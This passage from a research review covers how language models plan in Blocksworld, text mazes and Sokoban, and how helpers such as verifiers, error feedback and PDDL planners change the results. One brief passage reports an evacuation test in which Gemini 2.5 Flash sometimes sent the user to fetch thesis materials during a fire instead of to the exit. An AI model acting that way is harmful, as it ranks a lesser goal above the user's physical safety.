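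On larger tasks, that model shows how little the rules alone are worth. With six blocks, 72% of its plans were executable and none reached the goal. Its training walks were very short and were not heading anywhere in particular, so it had little chance to learn how to pursue a distant goal. The other two models reached the goal in more than half of the six-block tasks but in almost none with ten. (The scores for the model trained on Fast Downward's plans varied widely between training runs, by about 27 points at six blocks.)

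The probes could still identify allowed actions on the larger tasks, even where the plans failed. The information was therefore still present in the models' internal representations, but the models either did not use it or needed something else as well. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models relied on it, which would require changing the internal representation and checking whether the plan changed too.

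The same pattern appears when the rules change instead of the size. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40,000 tasks from ten competition domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains and for none of 500 tasks in two others. In the unfamiliar domains it rarely broke a precondition, but it looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Rewarding the model whenever VAL accepted its plan let it learn the familiar domains in fewer passes through the data, but the model still solved no tasks in the unfamiliar ones.

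## Mazes as text: the effect of format and size

A prompt can describe a maze as a drawing made of characters, as a list of connected cells or in ordinary sentences. A search program would find the same route from any of these, because they all define the same set of allowed moves, but language models do much better with some than others. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* measured the difference on mazes of 5×5 to 9×9 cells.

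### One maze, written two ways

Here is a small maze as a character grid, with # for a wall, S for the start and E for the exit:

```
col      0  1  2  3
row 0    S  .  #  .
row 1    #  .  .  .
row 2    .  .  #  .
row 3    .  #  .  E
```

And here is the same maze as a list of connected cells, with the row first and then the column:

```
(0,0)-(0,1)   (0,1)-(1,1)   (1,1)-(1,2)   (1,1)-(2,1)
(1,2)-(1,3)   (0,3)-(1,3)   (1,3)-(2,3)   (2,0)-(2,1)
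(2,0)-(3,0)   (2,3)-(3,3)   (3,2)-(3,3)
start (0,0)   exit (3,3)
```

Only one route leads to the exit: right, down, right, right, down, down. Most people would find it faster in the grid than in the list. But a language model receives the grid as one long string, in which neighbours in the same row are close together and the cell below is a whole row later. To check whether it can move down from (0,1), the model has to find the matching position in the next row, whereas the list includes that connection explicitly.

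The study tested three small models from 2025 (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) and DeepSeek-Chat on 50 mazes of each size. The table gives the percentage of correct routes when the models were prompted to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
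| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Three of the four models did far better with the list, while GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both.

However, the list format's advantage depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked only for the route, Gemini solved 8% of the 5×5 mazes in list form and 34% in grid form. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the list score to 86% but left the grid score at 34%. This may be because a list gives no overall picture, so a model has to chain look-ups together and needs room to write them down. Adding worked examples did not help much. With five examples, DeepSeek-Chat's score on 7×7 lists fell from 40% to 20%.

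With plain prompts, Claude Haiku scored 0% on lists of every size except 6×6, where it scored 28%. These scores were the same with zero, three and five examples, which suggests a problem with how it formatted its answers rather than with its spatial ability.

The size of the gap between the formats is also uncertain. The mazes contained loops and often had several routes, but a model got credit only for the exact route in the answer key. On the grids, moreover, all four models scored within eight points of one another at each of the sizes in the table. Models this different rarely fail at such similar rates, so something in the test may have held their grid scores down. (The paper's own sample grid has no route to the exit, though this may be only a slip in the illustration.)

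Other studies support the direction of the effect. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) compared four formats on mazes of 3×3 to 7×7 cells. Averaged over three models, the success rate was 34% with a list of the open cells' coordinates, 27% with sentences, 15% with a character map and 7% with an image. On real street maps, *GROKE* (2026) found that a text grid did worst and a structured list of places and links did best, with a 63% success rate at following directions. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), in which people and a model walk a maze together, gives the model a connection list for this reason.

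The language of the instructions can also matter. *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) had models move through mazes one step at a time, telling them where they were, where the exit was and how far they could go in each direction. The mazes and coordinates were the same in both languages tested, but Claude Sonnet 4 solved at least one maze at sizes up to 12×12 in English and only up to 8×8 in Icelandic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 both dropped from 11×11 to 8×8, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed no difference. With only five mazes per size, the difference between languages is statistically reliable only for all the models taken together.

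### Do models reuse a distance they have worked out?

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested whether models, like people, can work out how far apart two places are and then answer the next question about them from memory. Each prompt gave a maze as a list, followed by four true-or-false questions such as "is (4,3) closer to (0,3) than to (1,3)?", with distances measured along the corridors. The fourth question repeated the first.

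On the repeat question, Gemini usually carried out the whole search again and got 98% right on 5×5 mazes and 74% on 9×9. Claude Haiku often referred back to its earlier analysis, and its scores on the two questions were identical at every size. But its first answers were close to guesswork, so reusing them didn't help. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the first question at 9×9 and 42% on the repeat, so in at least 28% of the 9×9 mazes it either contradicted itself or failed to give a usable answer.

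The paper's conclusion that models treat each question as new and do not build up a lasting map seems too strong. Claude Haiku reused its results, and Gemini tended to start again, which was wasteful but a sensible way to get the right answer.

A second test asked the models three questions about the corners and centre of a maze and told them they could reuse earlier work. Accuracy on the third question was within three points of the average for the first two, which the paper takes as another sign that models do not combine what they know. But the third question compares two distances that neither earlier question involves, so there was little to reuse. GPT-5-mini's results also need careful interpretation, because it scored 4% on 9×9 mazes, where guessing would give 50%, so it must have left most of the questions without a usable answer.

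### Where a full route goes wrong

The study also trained T5, which had done well on PPNL's grids, to solve mazes. After training on 5×5 mazes, it solved 81% of new mazes of that size, 41% at 6×6 and 9% at 9×9. After training on 9×9 mazes, it still solved 78% at 5×5, so T5 generalized much better to smaller mazes than to larger ones.

Jiang and colleagues investigated which part of the task fails as mazes grow. They made 1,050 mazes from 3×3 to 30×30 cells, all without loops, so each had exactly one route to the exit. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three, solved 96% of the 3×3 mazes, 6% of the 10×10 mazes and none of the larger ones. The other two had dropped to 2% or less by 7×7.

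Many individual moves were legal even when the whole route failed. On mazes up to 7×7, at least 62% of moves were legal for every model and format, and usually more than 75%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can move correctly but cannot put a route together. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because under the pⁿ formula, a planner with a 75% chance of making each move legally would complete a ten-move route without an illegal move only 6% of the time.

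Better evidence comes from asking about one skill at a time. The researchers gave the models the same maze text as before, but asked a single multiple-choice question at one of three levels:

- **Neighbouring cells:** which directions are open from this cell?
- **Junctions:** is this cell a dead end, or which branch here leads to the exit?
- **Overall direction:** which way does the exit lie?

The table shows the results for 10×10 mazes, in percent.

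| Model | Full route | Open neighbours | Branch at a junction | Overall direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 34 | 62 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 36 | 33 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 38 | 50 | 34 |
| Guessing | about 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

GPT-4o usually identified the direction of the exit and usually chose the right branch, but it never completed a route. Prompt length was not the obstacle, since the models could list the open cells in a given row at least 92% of the time at every grid size. But they scored hardly better than guessing at identifying open neighbours, so it is difficult to say that they had all the separate skills and only failed to combine them.

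Jiang and colleagues also tested whether errors at individual junctions compound to explain the failures on whole mazes. On 7×7 mazes, the models picked the right branch 52% of the time when asked about one junction, and a typical route had about 4.5 junctions. Multiplying that accuracy across the route predicts a success rate of 0.52^4.5, or 5%, and the models actually solved 10%. On 10×10 mazes, with 48% accuracy and 5.5 junctions, the predicted rate is 2%, which matches the result. Compounding errors therefore account for most of the collapse, without any special difficulty in assembling a route.

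It does not account for what happened at the junctions themselves. If each choice were independent, a model would choose equally well during a route and when asked about the junction separately. In fact it chose worse during the route, and the gap widened with size:

| Maze size | Right branch, asked separately | Right branch, during a route |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 52% | 43% |
| 10×10 | 48% | 30% |
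| 30×30 | 40% | 12% |

This is the main reason to think that assembling the route is a weak step in its own right. But some of the gap may come from earlier mistakes, because once a route has gone wrong, later choices start from the wrong place. Sinha and colleagues had already found that models make more mistakes when their own record contains errors.

The most common illegal move was a jump to a cell that was not next to the previous one. Jumps rose from 8% of moves on 3×3 mazes to 38% at 20×20, while collisions with walls never exceeded 8%. The models were apparently failing to track their position. When Jiang and colleagues classified the first error in each of 1,484 failed routes, they attributed about 59% to junctions, 39% to local moves and 1% to overall direction.

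A small extra test used o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from early 2025, at its low reasoning setting. On 20×20 mazes, it identified the open neighbours almost perfectly and the overall direction 88% of the time, but it solved only 7% of full routes at 10×10 and none at 15×15. It was much worse at choosing the correct branch, with accuracy falling from 63% on the smallest mazes to 43%. Choosing branches may be the real difficulty, because in a maze without loops, the only sure way to know which branch leads to the exit is to follow it there. A question about one junction can therefore require most of the work of solving the maze.

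The researchers then had a program follow the corridors and back out of dead ends, so the model made choices only at junctions. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 2% to 94% at 7×7 and from 0% to 70% at 15×15. Without the automatic retreat and a prompt naming the type of cell, the rates were only 8% and 0%. Much of the improvement came from the program, since even random choices at junctions would eventually lead to the exit if the program remembered every dead end. At 15×15 the model made about 115 choices per maze, so it evidently explored many wrong branches.

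Stronger models can solve much larger mazes. In MazeEval, o3 solved every maze up to 15×15 and one 30×30 maze, but failed at 40×40. Most other models' performance dropped sharply at around 9×9, and every failure came from going in circles, with the model visiting the same cell ten times even though the prompt listed everywhere it had been. MazeEval reports the current position after each move, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, who asked for the whole route at once.

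### Complete maps, damaged maps and a fire

In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a route on a character map and list its coordinates. A run succeeded if the route was valid, the drawing matched the coordinates, and the rest of the map was unchanged. Three maps were complete, while two others contained cells marked "?" that the model had to decide whether it could cross. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

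| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Unknown cells, avoidable | Unknown cells, in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 93 | 73 | 90 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 3 8B drew parts of its route with question marks instead of asterisks, and often returned a map whose rows had collapsed or shifted. A robot that relied on such a drawing would have the wrong map as well as the wrong route. A low score can therefore reflect poor copying as much as poor planning. A test that required only coordinates would avoid this problem.

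Each figure comes from 100 runs on a single map, so GPT-4o's drop from 80% to 0% shows how it did on three particular maps, not how its success declines with difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on the easy map.

On the last map, every route to the goal crossed an unknown cell. Han and colleagues accepted either a route through an unknown cell or a statement that no route existed if such cells were blocked. GPT-5 gave the second answer in 27% of runs. Its failures included diagonal moves, which the rules did not allow.

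The evacuation test was a multiple-choice question about a fire, with no map. The prompt described what lay in front, behind, to the left and to the right, and the model chose a direction. All five models chose the exit every time in the simple version. The harder version added that the user's important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the exit in only 67% of runs. It sent the user to fetch the materials in 32% of runs, and to a server room that the prompt never mentioned in 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 still chose the exit every time.

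This failure has more to do with priorities than with finding a way out, and it was observed with only one prompt, repeated 100 times. Still, it shows that a model can produce an executable route to the wrong place.

GPT-5's perfect scores also depended on having the map as text. When shown five frames from a video, it correctly identified whether the camera had turned left or right only 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), most of the extra difficulty with images came from identifying the row and column of what was shown.

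### Harder puzzles for the newest models

In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on five planning puzzles. The model sees a picture of the board before each move and continues until it solves the puzzle or runs out of moves. An illegal move uses up a turn without changing the board, and the model isn't told why. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 13 models, solved 81.87% of the easy boards and 17.73% of the hard ones.

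| Puzzle | What the model has to do | What changes at the hard level | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | Rotate pipes until all of them connect to a source | Every cell has a pipe, some pipes cross, and the solution takes 40–48 turns instead of 23–27 | 99.3 | 10.0 |
| One Stroke | Draw one line that separates the colours on a board | 9 or 10 colours instead of 5 or 6, and a line of 40–44 moves instead of 20 | 95.3 | 46.0 |
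| Swap | Rearrange lettered blocks by swapping them with an empty cell | 24 blocks instead of 15, swaps only within the empty cell's row or column, and 40–44 moves instead of 11–18 | 100.0 | 2.7 |
| Chat Noir | Block cells one at a time to trap a moving cat | The cat looks three turns ahead, and blocking a cell next to it is never a winning first move | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Untangle | Move the ends of ropes until none of them cross | Two-thirds of the boards have four or five ropes instead of six | 18.0 | 23.3 |

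The drop is larger than longer solutions alone would cause. In One Stroke, the board size and rules stay the same. If each move carried the same risk of error as on the easy boards, GPT-6 Astra's 95% success rate over 20 moves would fall to about 90% over 42, but it solved only 46%. With the extra colours, an early part of the line can make it impossible to separate colours later. In Chat Noir, too, the benefit of the right first move appears only several turns later. Untangle is an exception because its "hard" level includes some easier boards.

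The other models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39% of the easy boards and almost none of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved as many planning competition tasks as the best classical planners, solved 7% of the easy boards and 1% of the hard ones, partly because it had to read pictures instead of PDDL files. Ge and colleagues examined a sample of failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older open model, InternVL3.5, and traced 90% of those in Pipe to misreading the board. In Swap, 67% came from misunderstanding the task. On easy boards, both models moved only blocks next to the gap, although the rules let them move any block. The evaluation also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, at least for its question-and-answer tasks, far fewer than Gemini had used on some competition tasks.

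People solved 99.87% of the easy boards. Most of the hard boards have no human score because Ge and colleagues made them after the human tests. Untangle is an exception, since its hard boards come from the earlier release, and people solved every Untangle board they tried at all three rope settings.

MindTopo also has a maze test in which the model finds connections instead of a route. The model sees a picture of a maze and has to name every marked point that connects to point A, or every coloured wall whose removal would join two points. GPT-6 Astra got 99% right on 6×6 mazes and 42% on mazes of 12×12 to 24×24. The larger mazes had simpler walls, without the diagonal and partial ones in the small mazes, but their routes were long and winding. On a 24×24 maze, every connection that counted towards a correct answer was at least 110 moves long and had at least 30 turns.

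## Sokoban: finding the stage at which planning fails

Sokoban is a Japanese computer game from the early 1980s in which the player walks around a warehouse and tries to push every box onto a marked cell. Walking into a box pushes it one cell in the same direction, if the cell beyond is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so one wrong move can make the level impossible, whereas a walker who takes a wrong turn in a maze can go back. Sokoban was one of the competition domains where Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed the best classical planner.

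### A push that cannot be undone

On this small board, P is the player, B is a box and G is the goal:

```
col      0  1  2  3  4
row 0    #  #  #  #  #
row 1    #  .  .  #  #
row 2    #  P  B  .  #
row 3    #  .  .  G  #
row 4    #  #  #  #  #
```

The box has to move one cell right and one cell down. Pushing it right first is allowed and puts it directly above the goal, but leaves it with walls above and to its right. The player would have to stand inside the wall at (1,3) to push it down, or inside the wall at (2,4) to push it left, so the box is in a deadlock and can never move again. The valid plan pushes the box down first and then right: up, right, down, left, down, right.

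After the bad push the player can still walk around, so the rest of the plan may be executable. Checking each action's preconditions would not reveal the mistake.

Some deadlocks are harder to see than a box in a corner. A box against a wall with no goal along it can be pushed along the wall but never away from it. Two boxes side by side against a wall block each other, so neither can be pushed. The documentation for JSoko, a Sokoban program, describes positions in which each box can reach a goal, but the boxes cannot all be on goals at once.

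Each push also changes where the player can walk and which other boxes can move. For this reason, *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) describes step-by-step decisions as inadequate and says the player has to think through how all the boxes interact before moving any of them. A conference talk, *Sokoban* (1999), put the typical solution at 260 steps, compared with 18 for Rubik's Cube, and the number of positions at about 10⁹⁸, compared with about 10¹⁹ for the cube. Unlike a turn of the cube, a push cannot always be undone.

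### How GridProbe separates the stages

A model that fails a level may have misread the board, misjudged what a move does, lost track of the position or chosen a bad plan. GridProbe, the benchmark that *Lost in the Grid* introduced in November 2026, tests these abilities separately. Its four probes could ask the following about the small board above:

- **Recognition:** what is in the marked cell? (A box.)
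- **Localisation:** which row and column is the marked cell in?
- **One-step prediction:** what happens if the player moves right? The possible outcomes are a walk, a push and three kinds of blocked move.
- **State tracking:** where is the player after each move in a given sequence? The sequences have 5, 10, 15 or 20 moves.

The main task is to solve 225 levels with one to three boxes, on boards from 6×6 to 10×10 cells including the outer wall. The researchers built the levels backwards, pulling boxes away from the goals, so every level has a solution. A solver's plans for these levels have a median of 19 moves. A model either writes its whole plan in one answer or plays interactively, making up to three moves before each new view of the board. It may use up to three times as many moves as the solver's plan. An interactive attempt ends early if the solver proves that the level has become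 impossible.

Every question comes once as an image and once as a grid of characters with the same information, so subtracting a model's accuracy on images from its accuracy on text shows how much worse it does with images. If a model solves 32.4% of levels from text and 5.8% from images, the difference is 26.6 percentage points.

The researchers then assign each model one main bottleneck, checking in this order:

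1. **Rule application:** the model's one-step predictions from text are not clearly better than 40%. The five outcomes are equally common, so a model that never predicts a blocked move can score at most 40%.
2. **Visual perception:** the model passes the first check but has a clear visual cost, both in recognition or localisation and in interactive solving.
3. **Planning:** neither of the above applies.

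The test therefore attributes failure to planning by ruling out other causes. A model can receive the planning label without failing often, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did on a maze version of the test after solving every maze interactively.

### Three kinds of failure

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the text score first and the image score second. Guessing would score 20% on one-step prediction.

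| Model | Localisation | One-step prediction | State tracking | Solved in one answer | Solved interactively |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 99.2 / 89.7 | 98.2 / 99.4 | 86.7 / 87.9 | 66.2 / 61.8 | 85.3 / 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 / 97.0 | 100 / 100 | 99.2 / 100 | 80.0 / 82.2 | 84.0 / 87.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 83.3 / 23.3 | 81.0 / 50.0 | 60.4 / 43.1 | 8.9 / 1.3 | 32.4 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 81.2 / 29.6 | 28.7 / 28.7 | 2.9 / 1.7 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
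| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 24.6 / 11.2 | 22.0 / 20.7 | 2.5 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.6 / 5.8 | 30.0 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 1.9 | 0 / 0 | 5.3 / 0.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 4.2 / 0.8 | 20.3 / 19.7 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The two proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the boards well and almost always predicted the result of a single move correctly. They did about as well with images as with text, so poor image perception does not explain their failures. GPT-6.1's success rate at solving a puzzle in one answer fell from 79% with one box to 45% with three when it was given images, and from 77% to 53% when it was given text.

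Regularly showing the models the updated board improved GPT-6.1's results by 19.5 points and Gemini's by 4.9, which fits with GPT-6.1 being worse at tracking the board's state. Even with these updates, the two models failed 140 times across both formats, and 131 of those failures were deadlocks.

Deadlocks are the usual way to fail at Sokoban, so their number alone does not establish the cause. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking often misread the images, and 157 of its 212 failed interactive attempts from images ended in a deadlock. The evidence for a planning problem in the proprietary models is their deadlocks together with their high probe scores.

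That case has some gaps. The state-tracking probe tests only the player's position, so it could miss errors in tracking the boxes. For these two models, the researchers also ran the one-step prediction and state-tracking probes only on the two smaller board sizes. Many of the deadlocks were also simple. When GPT-6.1 wrote its whole plan from an image, 24 of its 37 deadlocks came from pushing a box into a corner or against a wall. The model may have lost track of the box, or failed to recognize that the level could no longer be solved. A fifth probe, testing whether the model can tell if a level is still solvable, would help to distinguish these explanations.

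Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model from Alibaba, had the clearest problem with images. Its localisation score fell from 83.3% with text to 23.3% with images, and was only 8.8% on 12×12 boards. Printing row and column numbers around the image raised the overall score to 75.4%. In one-step prediction from images, 78% of its wrong answers misplaced the player's starting cell, so it was often applying the correct rule from the wrong position.

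The other four open models could not reliably predict one move even from text. The researchers then removed the board and told the models what was in the two cells ahead of the player. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct answered 98.3% correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 96.3% and InternVL3.5-8B 89.0%. These three models could apply the rules but could not reliably find the relevant cells on a board. MiniCPM-V 4.6 answered only 22.7% correctly and seemed unable to apply the rules.

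Written reasoning probably accounts for much of the difference between the Qwen models. The 8B Thinking and Instruct models have the same architecture, but the Thinking model reasons before it answers. It scored 81% on one-step prediction from text, and the Instruct model scored 22%. The gap was similar for the text-only Qwen3-8B, which scored 85.7% with reasoning switched on and 22.3% with it off.

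GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved between 82% and 100% of mazes with the same graphics but no boxes, depending on the format and whether they saw the board again. Every maze move is reversible, which probably helped. But the maze routes were also shorter, with at most 17 moves compared with up to 67 in Sokoban, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of irreversible pushes.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's poor vision was also easier to detect when planning was easier. When the model had to solve Sokoban in one answer, it scored only 7.6 points lower from images than from text, because it solved few levels even from text. In interactive mazes, the gap was 37.7 points.

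### Training the stage that failed

If Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking failed because it misread the board, teaching it to read boards should help it solve them. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions about the contents and positions of cells, with no mention of moves or plans. They changed only the parts that process images, not the language model.

For comparison, they trained the language model on 8,000 levels with the solver's solutions. In another run, they trained the image-processing parts on 20,000 solved levels, to match the amount of board-reading practice. The table shows accuracy from images in percent, with a dash where the researchers did not report a result.

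| Test | Before training | Board reading | Solutions, language model | Solutions, image parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 23.3 | 90.8 | – | 2.9 |
| One-step prediction | 50.0 | 89.3 | 56.0 | – |
| State tracking | 43.1 | 67.9 | – | – |
| Sokoban, one answer | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Sokoban, interactive | 5.8 | 20.4 | 5.3 | – |
| Maze, one answer | 13.8 | 67.1 | – | 11.1 |

This is much stronger evidence about cause than the probe scores alone. The part of the model that reasons had not changed, so the improvement must have come from better reading. The improvement also carried over to mazes, which were not in the training data.

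Practice at reading boards did not help models that had other bottlenecks. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's localisation score to 100%, but the model's score for one-step predictions stayed at 20.7%. Adding training on single moves raised that score to 84.3%, but the model still could not track a sequence of moves and solved no levels. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, another open model, also learned to read the boards but did not become noticeably better at solving them. The researchers had predicted this because the model solved only 3.1% of levels even when given the boards as text.

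Training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read images better did not fix its planning either. It still ended 155 of the 225 interactive levels in a deadlock, compared with 157 before. The training also lowered its success from images on mazes drawn by a different program from 49.3% to 17.5%, and its score on a general image test from 73.2% to 56.0%. Adding row and column numbers to the image is a safer remedy, and it raised interactive Sokoban success to 18.7% without any training.

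Training on solutions lowered the model's success at interactive Sokoban from text from 32.4% to 18.7%, even as it got better at predicting the solver's moves. This training rewarded only the final string of moves, not any reasoning that led to it. Models trained to write only moves had also done badly on distant goals in larger grids. The result is a reason not to train models to copy solutions, but it does not show that training cannot improve planning.

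The training experiments suggest that misreading is one cause of failure in one small model. Nobody has run similar training experiments to test whether poor planning causes the failures of GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### One box in a long corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes almost everything that makes Sokoban difficult. Its levels are corridors one cell wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player solves each level by moving repeatedly in the same direction. The corridors are 5 to 100 cells long, and each appears in four orientations.

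Monti and colleagues tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, and asked each for the whole plan at once. Accuracy fell sharply when the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. They attribute this mainly to counting errors, in which the models lost track of how long the puzzle's corridor was. On longer corridors, the models often repeated the same move or thought until they ran out of tokens.

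An answer had to match the correct sequence exactly. One push too many counted as a failure, even though the box would already be on the goal and against the end wall. Under GridProbe's rules, the extra push would change nothing and the level would count as solved.

Monti and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner. The model described each corridor in PDDL, and the planner then searched for a solution. This helped only modestly. The PDDL contained syntax errors in just seven cases across four rounds of 80 corridors. More often, the syntax was correct but the description gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem. Vertical corridors, where each cell is on a new line, were especially difficult.

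The paper's suggestion of a fundamental limit on how far ahead these models can plan seems too strong. GPT-5's 1,729-step lift plan was far longer than these Sokoban plans, but the PDDL gave every floor a name, so the model did not have to count identical characters. GPT-5-mini is smaller than GPT-5, so the comparison isn't exact, but plan length cannot be the whole problem. A corridor with one box has no deadlocks, as Monti and colleagues acknowledge, so it tests counting and state tracking more than choosing a plan.

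### Correcting the first wrong step

If a model keeps making the same kind of illegal move, a few well-chosen examples in the prompt may help. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, developed a method called L-ICL (localised in-context learning) to find those examples:

1. The prompt describes several small operations, such as listing the moves allowed from a cell. It includes no code for them, so the model has to work out the answers itself.
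2. The model solves a practice problem and writes down the result of each operation.
3. A simulator finds the first illegal move. Later moves are ignored, because they start from a position that could never occur.
4. The program adds the correct answer for that step to the prompt. For example, it might add that only north and south are allowed from cell (3,4).
5. After a batch of practice problems, the model continues with the improved prompt.

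In the Sokoban and grid tasks, the program could also correct the first legal move that took the player off a shortest solution. After practice, the model plans in a single answer without the simulator.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, on 100 new problems of each type. "Before" uses the same style of prompt without corrections, and "after" adds the corrections from 60 practice problems. Kumar and Cohen use "valid" for plans this report calls executable, and "successful" for plans this report calls valid.

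| Task | Executable (%), before → after | Valid (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 40 → 89 | 33 → 89 |
| 10×10 maze | 20 → 40 | 16 → 21 |
| Sokoban layouts without boxes | 21 → 63 | 17 → 49 |
| Sokoban with one box | 19 → 46 | 13 → 20 |
| Blocksworld with five blocks | 50 → 68 | 48 → 66 |

On the two-room grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections worked far better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions, which produced valid plans only 9% of the time. Kumar and Cohen argue that most of a complete solution covers steps the model already gets right.

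It is less clear that the corrections must come from the model's first error. In a separate maze test with Claude Haiku 4.5, 57% of plans were valid with first-error corrections, compared with 51% with correct examples chosen at random. The difference was much larger without a map in the prompt, where the rates were 30% and 8%.

In Sokoban with one box, the corrections more than doubled the share of executable plans but raised the share of valid plans by only seven percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance with 100 problems. About 26% of the plans followed every rule and still failed. The model did much better on similar layouts without a box, but the box adds both another object to track and the possibility of a deadlock, so the study cannot show which caused more trouble.

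Kumar and Cohen also report that the share of executable plans that entered a "trap", a position with no solution, fell from 50% to 10% after 210 practice problems. But they give this figure for the layouts without boxes, where they say every move is reversible, so it is unclear what the figure measured. They do not think local corrections can fully prevent traps, because a model can learn that a push is allowed without learning that the level will be impossible three moves later. They suggest adding a search program to look ahead.

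## Replanning with error messages, simulators and route planners

Kumar and Cohen put their corrections in the prompt before the model began to plan. A program can also help after a plan has failed, or while the model is choosing its next action. Take the three-block task again, where C sits on A, B stands next to them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Suppose a model's plan opens with "pick up A", which is impossible. It might get four kinds of help:

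| Help | What the program returns | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | Step 1 fails because A is not clear. | Write a better plan |
| Simulator | The action fails. C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the arm is empty. | Find the cause, choose the next action and judge whether it is getting closer to the goal |
| List of legal moves | Unstack C from A, or pick up B. | Choose the move that leads to the goal |
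| Planner | The complete six-step plan | Carry it out |

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues, who argued that language models cannot plan on their own, also proposed a way to use them. Their LLM-Modulo framework lets a model guess and leaves the checking to other programs:

1. The model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics, such as the verifier VAL, check whether it is correct. Soft critics look at matters such as style and the user's preferences.
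3. If the plan fails, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. The prompt may only ask for another attempt, or it may name one fault, list all of them or suggest a replacement for part of the plan.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop repeats until every hard critic accepts one or the attempts run out.

When VAL critiqued its plans for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems, up from about 34% and 14% with a single attempt. In Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because it rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan. The loop is sound because VAL rejects invalid plans, but it is not complete, because it finds a valid plan only if the model proposes one.

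Some of the improvement comes from trying again. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) separated this effect from that of error messages by varying the feedback the model received after a failure. The model solved 40% of tasks without feedback, 74% with feedback only on whether each plan was valid, and 86% when the feedback also identified the first action that failed and why. Listing all the errors also gave 86%. About three-quarters of the gain therefore required no diagnosis. The other 12 points were six tasks out of 50, few enough that chance could account for them.

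The checking had to come from outside the model, at least in 2024. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that success rose with each round and then levelled off when a reliable program checked the answers, but usually fell when the model checked its own. In Blocksworld, self-criticism helped a little. Kambhampati and colleagues describe how self-criticism can do harm in graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points need different colours. GPT-4 sometimes produced a correct colouring by luck, failed to identify it as correct and replaced it with a wrong one.

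### LLM+P and the risk of a wrong description

A second approach leaves the search to a classical planner instead of the language model. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate a task from English into a PDDL task file. The planner then found a plan, and GPT-4 translated it back into English. A human expert supplied the domain file, which contains the rules for the actions, and one example task with its translation. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a valid plan, out of 20 in each of seven domains.

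| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 90 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50 | 100 |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25 | 85 |
| Termes (building structures from blocks) | 0 | 20 |
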